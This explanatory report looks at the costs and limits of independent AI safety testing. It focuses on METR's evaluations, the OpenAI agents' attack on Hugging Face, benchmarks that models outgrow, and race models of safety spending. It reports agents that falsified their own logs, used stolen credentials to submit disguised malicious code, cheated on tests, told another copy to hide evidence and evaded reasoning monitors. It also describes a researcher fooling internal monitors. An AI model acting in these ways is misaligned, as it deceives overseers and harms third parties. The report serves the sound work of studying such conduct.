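The forty-hour task costs about 15 times as much as the shorter one. The costs of human timing and computing grow fastest, each rising fortyfold with the length of the task. The real increase could be larger, since people probably fail long tasks more often. If only a quarter of attempts at the forty-hour task succeeded, getting two usable times would take eight attempts and cost $16,000.

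Most of this money is spent once. After building and timing the forty-hour task, a tester can run a second model on it for $3,040, and testing ten models lowers the average cost to $4,840 per model. A task that becomes too easy within a few months, or leaks into models' training data, can't be reused enough to spread out its cost this way.

A set of 30 forty-hour tasks would cost about $630,000 for the first model. That is under 1% of what donors promised METR in 2026, so money doesn't explain why METR has timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimates the times for the rest. With four attempts at each task, the set would need 4,800 hours of expert work, nearly twice the total in the original study, from people willing to spend a week on each attempt. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, because many would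 have to quit their jobs. A single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, which METR could easily pay if it could find someone suitable.

Estimating how long people take to complete tasks, rather than timing them, saves money and recruiting effort, but the estimates are less reliable. Even measured times depend heavily on who does the work. When METR gave outside contractors problems from its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who regularly maintained it.

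### What testers actually pay

Published computing costs vary far more than the example suggests. The cheapest test on the public leaderboard averages $13 per evaluation, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). Running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's tests costs a median of about $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). A single pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software problems that include images, cost more than $2,200 for one of the three models in *EarlyEval* (2026). *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites an experiment in which changing the software that connects a model to its tools produced a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks.

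Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how these costs changed, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the best available model on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends are possible because the newest models use much more computing per question. For example, if the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, running the best model costs ten times more.

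Safety testers have to examine the newest model, so they pay the rising price. In the forty-hour example, one year of such growth would raise the computing cost from $640 to between $1,920 and $11,520. At the top of that range, computing would be the largest expense. METR's funding grew by a factor of at most about 2.3 a year between 2024 and 2026, less than the threefold increase at the bottom of the range.

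The upper figure is uncertain. Only five to seven models per test ever held the record in this dataset, so one expensive model can change the trend considerably. The average cost of running all models on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used software test, stayed roughly constant, though some models cost thousands of dollars to run. However, the dataset leaves out newer tests of agents and long documents, which Gundlach and colleagues describe as increasingly unaffordable for academic groups. They argue that these costs have already moved some of this work to private companies with more capital, which publish only part of what they find.

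Some test material has to be bought. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. He said that to build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the other bidders. At those prices, buying 40 vulnerabilities for a test would cost $2 million to $4 million, not including the cost of running models on it.

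One developer dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could find new vulnerabilities by itself on the open internet. That would avoid the purchase, but the tester would have no known answers to score the model against, and the model would be searching for weaknesses in software that other people use.

Investigations can cost more in computing than any of these standard tests. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models during its six days on site, ten times what the public leaderboard spent on all its runs. The staff cost much less. Even if all three investigators had earned $503,000 a year, the highest salary METR was advertising that summer, their pay for four weeks would have totaled about $116,000.

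The value of these credits is one of the few published figures for the free access that METR's budget omits. METR would need to carry out nearly 180 investigations of this size in a year for the credits to match the $71 million that donors promised. Its routine use of models may add a good deal more, but the comparison makes it less likely that free access closes much of the spending gap with developers.

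### The shortage of evaluators

The salaries METR offers support Beth Barnes's view that it lacks talent rather than money. When she spoke in summer 2026, METR had around 35 employees and was advertising pay of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard. At that salary, all $71 million would pay for 47 people for three years. METR also has to cover computing and other costs, but most of its staff presumably earn less than the maximum, so it could afford to grow considerably if it found the right people.

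Companies that train agents or run their own safety tests want the same skills as METR: building difficult tasks, getting the best performance out of a model and noticing when it cheats. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", so the difference in basic pay may be small. But as a nonprofit, METR has no shares to give its staff, and shares in a fast-growing developer can be worth more than the salary.

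Developers can also offer experts closer access to their technology. In Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, a June 2026 issue of the newsletter Transformer, Celia Ford writes about the outside experts whom AI companies had recently hired. She reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors in philosophy, political science and economics. She thinks access may attract experts even more than pay, because people outside a company can't examine its newest systems or see how it makes decisions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI that month, gave a similar reason for his move.

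Ford's examples are economists, philosophers and a policy adviser, so they illustrate how industry attracts experts but not how many evaluators leave. A few people have moved between METR and AI companies, in both directions. One of the 26 people who wrote METR's time-horizon paper listed Anthropic as his new employer, and Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. Ford goes too far when she describes every expert hired by industry as lost to nonprofit and public research, because some return with experience they could not have gained elsewhere.

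When an evaluator joins a developer's safety team, the total amount of safety work may not fall. But outside testing loses that person, who now reports to the company whose models need checking. The number of candidates who turn down METR to join a developer would indicate how much competition contributes to the shortage of outside evaluators. If most of the applicants METR rejects lack the skills, training new evaluators would help more than raising salaries.

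### Access as a separate limit

In 2024, METR considered developers' willingness to share access and information a bigger obstacle than its own capacity, though it acknowledged that it was too small to promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice. Access mattered most for work that needed few METR staff, such as reviewing a company's proposed safety policy or placing one employee inside the company to observe.

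METR's more recent emphasis on hiring may partly reflect better access, which creates work for more people. It now has six evaluators at Anthropic, out of a staff of fewer than 50. Similar teams at all five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI would take 30 people.

Access remains a limit in more ordinary evaluations. Testers often share a single connection to a model, with capped usage, according to Axios. They soon reach the cap and can't finish large tests before the model is released. A bigger budget wouldn't help, because the developer sets the cap.

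The Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of how token limits can slow an evaluation. METR had about 1,300 transcripts by the end, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). OpenAI at first let the investigators use 40 million tokens a minute for their analysis. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, an AI model would need about 2 hours and 40 minutes to read them all once at that rate. METR eventually ran twelve searches through the full set, which would take more than 32 hours, most of the two-day visit that OpenAI originally planned. OpenAI later raised the limit to 400 million tokens a minute, which would cut the total to a little over three hours.

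Time on site and the choice of data mattered even more. METR started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and received roughly 200 more during the first visit. After a second visit, OpenAI calculated that these transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' relevant activity. It then invited METR back for two more days and provided almost 1,200 transcripts, including some METR already had. The final collection covered a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board.

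On this third visit, METR found that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 7% of the transcripts contained commands that differed from what the agents had run. METR would have missed this if it had stopped after the planned two days. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but it decided whether they happened, and no amount of funding would have let METR insist on them.

METR could not query the unreleased model behind most of the attack either. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and that its own researchers had no access to it. Giving METR an employee's access would therefore not have helped, so comparing outsiders' access with employees' doesn't always show what an investigation lacks.

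OpenAI's November programme gives outside evaluators formal access but still limits it. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, and will choose which employees Apollo can interview. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. METR will do a narrower assessment than it had proposed. In October, METR had argued that outside experts should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

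Some restrictions are reasonable, because giving an outsider wide access to a developer's systems puts its trade secrets and security at risk. But an evaluator who can't choose which data to see or whom to interview can't tell how much is missing. METR could estimate the gap in its transcripts only because it had a full copy of the message board to compare them with.

### Whether AI can do the evaluating

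Testers could let AI agents do more of the evaluating if skilled people are scarce and the agents can work for hours on complex tasks. METR already does this. Its three Hugging Face investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they say without AI the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

The agents did well on at least one large technical job. Most actions in the transcripts had no recorded time, so METR had the agents write software to estimate when they occurred. The investigators could measure the software's accuracy because some times were known, and in about 139,000 checks the median error was 12 seconds. These checks over-represented stretches where known times were close together, and a few estimates elsewhere were off by hours.

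The agents did worse when the work required judgement or a thorough search. One missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When METR tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, it found only 3 of those agents in the transcripts it had, while OpenAI searched the same set more carefully and found 6. An early search for deception missed the falsified commands. A later search for them found 96 transcripts but missed some falsification by the agent that had started the message board.

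The AI analysis also tended to favour the agents under investigation. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The AI that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second AI to review the case, it said the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, since other agents had approved it. An investigator who relied on either AI would have underestimated the problem.

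Checking the agents' work takes expert time that METR lacks. The agents produced more than a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand, and the most important findings were easy to overlook. For three of the twelve large searches, the investigators had no time to read and use much of the output from the full set of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, wrote afterwards that the output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. It also found that better instructions improved the results somewhat, so haste and unfamiliar methods may explain part of the problem.

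Researchers are also trying to cut costs by running less of each test. *EarlyEval* predicts from the first part of an agent's run whether the agent will succeed, which saves computing while largely preserving the ranking of agents on three tests. This is useful for comparing models but less suitable for finding dangerous behaviour, which may appear late in a run. In the Hugging Face case, for example, the agents set up their message board on 8 July but didn't begin the main attack until 11 July.

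A more serious objection is that AI evaluators may not be independent of what they evaluate. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR then used the same model to analyse the attack. The investigators found no specific case in which the model lied to them, but they could not rule it out and weren't confident they would have noticed. Using another developer's model might reduce this risk, but OpenAI would then have to let a competitor's system read its confidential transcripts.

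## Whether testing keeps up with model releases

Testing can fall behind AI development in four ways. A developer may give testers too little time before a release, testers may skip some models, models may become too capable for the existing tests, and a model may do harm inside the company before any outsider examines it. Outdated tests are the best documented of these problems, while the evidence on testing time is weak. In 2026, some outside testers avoided testing too late by examining models that developers had not yet released.

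### How long testers get

Complaints about short testing windows go back at least to April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate some new models, compared with several months in the past. OpenAI replied that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating tests.

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to test models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. These are anonymous accounts rather than systematic measurements, and the article doesn't say how many testers complained or which developers they meant. Testers who get little time may also be more likely to talk to a reporter than those who get more.

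Testers could show whether testing keeps up with model releases by stating in every report when they first got access to the model. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol but not when access began, so readers can't calculate how long METR had to test it.

Whether a few days is enough depends on the test. Measuring a model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In theory the 1,000 or so runs take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because its systems break or a task needs fixing. Several people then review the runs that look like cheating.

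OpenAI's point about automation therefore applies to only part of the work. The runs are already automatic and take about a day when nothing goes wrong. A tester with five days could collect most of METR's data but would struggle to check it. A set of questions with known answers would take much less time.

The June presidential order allows federal agencies at most 30 days, which would be enough for two rounds of a two-week evaluation. Nonprofits have to negotiate how much time they get.

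### Which releases outsiders covered

METR dates its publications, so its coverage is fairly easy to check. The table compares eleven releases from 2026 with METR's first separate result on each. Epoch AI supplies the release dates for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but its dates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are for the Pro versions. R&D World reported that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to "trusted partners" on 26 June, and Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* dates the public release to 9 July. AFP, Reuters and 9to5Google reported the launches of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

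| Model | Release in 2026 | METR's first separate result | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | Time horizon, 20 February | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Time horizon, 20 February | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | Time horizon, 15 April | Not stated |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | Time horizon, 10 April | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | Time horizon, 8 May | An early version of the model |
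| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | None before 20 November | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | None before 20 November | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June (partners), 9 July (public) | Evaluation, 26 June | Before release, including the model's raw reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September (selected customers) | Capability update, 20 November | Public model |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Evaluation, 22 September | Before release |
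| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September (restricted access) | None before 20 November | |

METR had access before release and published on launch day for two of the eleven models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Its first results for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra came 15, 36 and 78 days after launch. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and METR was preparing harder tasks during the 78-day gap.

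Other outsiders examined some of the same models. Apollo Research assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested what GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, assessing the company's evidence without running new tests.

A model marked "None" in the table may still have been tested. METR says it has limited capacity and may skip releases, and in August it listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without time horizons. But METR may also have tested a model without publishing a time horizon, because it publishes one only when it trusts the estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol still had no entry in METR's log of time horizons in August, though METR had tested it in June.

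Confidentiality can also keep test results from the public. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from sharing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions, but readers would have no way to tell if OpenAI had blocked one.

Governments may test more models than their publications suggest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on tests of more than 30 leading systems over two years, about one every three and a half weeks, but described trends across those systems instead of reporting fully on each. The developers of all three models marked "None" in the table have testing agreements with CAISI, so the US government may have tested those models without publishing the results.

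METR is publishing fewer model reports. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine for 2025 and two for 2026 by 20 November. METR also added no entries to its chart of time horizons from 8 May until at least 6 October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Five of the models in the table came out during those months.

Lack of money is an unlikely reason, because METR was raising record sums. Part of the fall was deliberate, as METR announced in its progress report for November 2025 that it would start assessing each company periodically instead of concentrating on single models. Counting model reports therefore understates how much outside testing METR did in 2026, although a customer who wanted to know about GPT-5.5 was still worse off.

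### Tests that models outgrow

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different time horizons from the same runs. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

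METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

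The estimates are so far apart because of the curve that METR fits to its results. If β in the formula for the time horizon is 1, the formula reduces to:

h = t × p / (1 − p)

Suppose a tester has ten tasks that each take people 16 hours, and a model solves four honestly, cheats on five and fails one. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 90% if it counts as success. METR's real calculation uses all of its tasks, but the example shows how the scoring rule alone can change the result.

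| How the tester scores cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 4 of 10 | 10.7 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 4 of 5 | 64 hours |
| As success | 9 of 10 | 144 hours |

By the same arithmetic, the estimate is unstable when it rests on a small number of long tasks. If the model solves nine of the ten tasks instead of eight, its estimated time horizon rises from 64 to 144 hours. With 100 such tasks, solving 81 instead of 80 would raise it only from 64 to about 68 hours. If the model solves every task, the formula gives no finite answer.

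METR's January 2026 revision more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But in its February progress report, METR already described the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Without a reliable measurement from its own test, METR based its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and was not significantly beyond other leading models. That judgement may well be right, but relying on OpenAI's scores made the evaluation less independent.

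An estimate can also mislead even without cheating. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy", and Lee points out that the interval around the newer figure was too wide to tell whether progress had accelerated.

The trend across many models is more reliable than the figure for any one of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But taking failed human attempts into account raised individual models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would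 shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The author is pseudonymous and AI wrote nearly all of the code, so the exact figures need checking. If they are right, METR can say with some confidence how fast models are improving, but not whether a particular model has passed a particular threshold, which release decisions usually depend on.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry's claims, argues that the alarm about outgrown tests is exaggerated. He notes that Claude Mythos Preview exhausted METR's tasks only at a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. He is right about the room at 80%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's time horizon at that rate at about 4 hours, well below the 16-hour limit. But METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. If both double roughly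 every four months, the best models would reach 16 hours at 80% within about eight months of Claude Mythos Preview. A 95% standard would last longer, but it would need many more tasks and would be more sensitive to faulty ones. Even a 50% success rate may be worrying if someone can try an attack repeatedly.

Ramez Naam argues that METR's tasks overstate what models can do in real work. He calculates from company data that models reach 80% success on tasks of around 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for faulty tools and unclear instructions, and around nine minutes inside Google. Estimates derived from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of this gap arises because the contractors METR times work more slowly. Even so, a model too capable for METR's tests to measure may be unable to do jobs of the same length inside a company.

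Other tests have the same problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% or higher on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. The test designers now need longer tasks, and the curve they normally use fits the results less well. Axios reports that Cisco built its own benchmark because it had no better way to measure what its security models could do. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, suspects that when every model scores 95%, developers may have trained on the test.

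Replacing easy tasks with harder ones won't help if models behave differently during a test. Lawrence Chan told Axios that models increasingly recognise evaluations, so testers have to guess how the same model would act when it doesn't think anyone is watching. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of this awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests the newer model was also better at evading systems that monitor its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and infers from similar scores on OpenAI's alignment tests that testers are falling behind. The scores alone can't establish that, because an equally well-behaved model would also get them.

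METR published a harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026. The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The Information reported that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

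The models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, so METR still needs people to design replacements for tests that have become too easy. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised by these failures and said that much more work is needed.

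More than six months passed between METR's warning about its old tasks in May and the November update. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every 3.6 months, it grew to about three and a half times its starting level while METR lacked a reliable measure for the strongest models. The new tasks will also become outdated. At that rate, models would go from completing 40-hour tasks, a working week, to 160-hour tasks, about a month of work, in a little over seven months. Soon after that, METR will need still longer tasks, which cost more and are harder to find people for.

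### Harm before a public release

Before customers can buy a model, its developer runs it during training, tests it and often gives it to its own staff. An evaluation just before public release comes after most of this activity, as it would have in the Hugging Face case.

This matters most for the risks METR studies. A model could speed up the development of its successors, or copy itself and operate beyond human control, even if no customer used it. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it therefore also estimated how dangerous OpenAI's models might become over the following six months, by extending the trend in their capabilities.

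That method is weak because it assumes no sharp break in the trend. METR later estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considers the estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If progress doubled in speed, a forecast meant to cover a year of progress at the old rate would cover only six months. OpenAI may not have accelerated by the same amount as Anthropic.

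Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR estimated 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index, partly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at the public models could claim that the pace of progress had not changed apart from one jump. Outsiders who test only released models can therefore underestimate both what a developer's best model can do and how soon the next one will arrive.

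A pre-release test also reveals little about whether a model has learned to hide bad behaviour. METR was partly reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents during internal use, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR reasoned that the same monitoring would probably catch worse behaviour, such as systematically seeking power. If a later model misbehaves less, it may have become safer, or training may have taught it to avoid detection. METR says testers can't tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

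Testing earlier is riskier for the developer because an unfinished model and its training records are more sensitive than a product about to go on sale. The work can also be wasted if the developer changes the model afterwards. But a tester who sees only the final version has no record of the misbehaviour that training removed or made harder to see.

### Assessments that did not wait for a launch

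METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the best evidence that outsiders can examine models before the public gets them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how the companies themselves used those models. METR studied AI agents inside the companies rather than a product at launch, and asked whether those agents could and would start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

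METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Companies also privately reported incidents and described their monitoring. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. To finish hard tasks, or appear to finish them, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

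METR's report concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It also warned that sturdier rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. Less than two months later, OpenAI's agents organised themselves on an unauthorised message board and attacked Hugging Face. The breach doesn't exactly match METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the agents itself, but the agents coordinated without permission, much as METR had feared.

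The report came in time to warn OpenAI and the other developers, but METR had no power to make them act on it. It was already somewhat dated when METR published it in mid-May, because it covered February and March. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by almost half in two months. The report also left out xAI and the Chinese developers.

METR also tested the systems meant to catch a misbehaving agent. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing an AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which correspond to a model's written reasoning. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks on a similar exercise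 at OpenAI and found several new vulnerabilities. Such tests remain useful after a new model launches, because a company may use the same monitoring for several models.

METR had still more time for the study of Anthropic's speed-up. Four researchers spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and could examine training data, computing use and results from unreleased models. They finished on 29 October and METR published a week later, much faster than with the Frontier Risk Report. Longer access and earlier testing let METR find out more, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check much more than before and have to rely on METR's judgement.

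These projects show that periodic assessment is possible, at least for a few cooperative developers. They don't replace tests of individual models, because a model can acquire a new ability between two assessments, and whoever decides whether to release it needs to know what that model can do. Embedded evaluators could shorten the gap because they are already at the company when a new model appears.

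At least one release was reportedly delayed partly because testing arrangements weren't ready. In June 2026, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet because of concerns about its cyber capabilities. Similar concerns had led the government to block deployment of Anthropic's Fable earlier that month. Citing Axios, Hashim reports that the GPT-5.6 delay was partly to give the government time to finish its framework for testing and evaluation. Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

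The public release came 13 days after the preview began on 26 June, roughly the time METR needs for one time-horizon evaluation. The delay is evidence that commercial pressure does not always decide when a model comes out. It is weaker evidence that testing caught up, because the government was reportedly waiting for a framework to be ready, not for the results of a particular test. METR published its evaluation on the first day of the preview, and OpenAI's selected customers could use the model throughout the delay.

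## Why competition could reduce spending on safety

Giving outside testers two more weeks with an unreleased model delays its release, and rivals can use that time to win customers. The argument that competition crowds out safety work is based on choices like this one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made the argument for AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three worked at OpenAI.

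Safety work takes time, money or computing power that a developer could use to make its models more capable. The first company to offer a new ability can sign up customers who find it hard to switch later, and can secure scarce chips, data and researchers. Much of the harm from an accident falls on people who neither own the company nor buy from it, so the company has too little reason to prevent accidents. When one developer speeds up by cutting safety work, its rivals fall behind unless they do the same, so each does less safety work than they would all choose if they decided together.

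Even a developer that cares about safety may cut it if it expects all its competitors to do so. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, an assumption they find implausible but use to study a bad case.

### A two-developer example

Suppose two developers are about to launch competing models in a market worth $10 billion in profit. Each can finish its safety tests, or cut them short and launch earlier. If both make the same choice, each earns $5 billion. If only one cuts its tests short, it launches first and earns $7 billion, while the other earns $3 billion.

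Each developer that cuts its tests adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a serious accident. An accident costs each developer $10 billion, whoever caused it, because customers leave and governments restrict the whole industry. It costs the public $30 billion. So on average, when one developer cuts its tests, A and B lose $1 billion each and the public loses $3 billion.

| | A's expected profit | B's expected profit | Expected harm to the public |
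|---|---|---|---|
| Both finish their tests | $5 billion | $5 billion | None |
| Only A cuts | $6 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Only B cuts | $2 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| Both cut | $3 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion |

If B finishes its tests, A makes $6 billion by cutting its own and $5 billion by finishing them. If B cuts, A makes $3 billion by cutting and $2 billion by finishing. A makes more by cutting either way, and so does B. Both therefore cut and make $3 billion each, although they would have made $5 billion each if both had finished.

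These invented figures leave out the price of the tests because it is tiny compared with the sales at stake. On the earlier estimate, a set of 30 forty-hour tasks would cost about $630,000, while A wins $2 billion in sales by launching first. A developer that cuts outside tests mostly saves time. Safety research, by contrast, can require a lot of computing and many expensive staff.

### Racing to the precipice

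*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of this argument. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, which is success with probability s and disaster with probability 1 − s.

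A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, ability decides most races, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

The simplest case is the one in which teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Every team then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. It also runs an extra risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

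s = µ / (e × n)

The safety level can't go above 1. When there are two teams and µ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same values of µ and e, the chance of disaster is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The values in the table come from their formulas with µ = 2.

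| Chance of disaster | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Teams know only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Teams know everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, as expected, but it also rises when teams know each other's capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With enmity (e) at 1, a team that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a team that is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2, because anything safer would let the second team overtake it by taking more risk. Teams that don't know each other's capabilities can't cut safety in response to a close race.

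In some cases, more teams make disaster less likely. When µ is 4, e is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take large risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When µ and e are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

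The percentages depend on values of µ and e that nobody has measured. The model also has one race with one winner, whereas real developers release several AI models a year and the company in second place still has customers.

### What later models change

Teams in the 2013 model have no budget, so a team's precautions lower its score but don't take money or computing from anything else. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, which is much closer to the question of whether competition reduces safety's share. In this model, when more firms divide the same total resources, the industry shifts towards speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if one of them succeeds.

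They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving artificial general intelligence only when the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect to lose by succeeding. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

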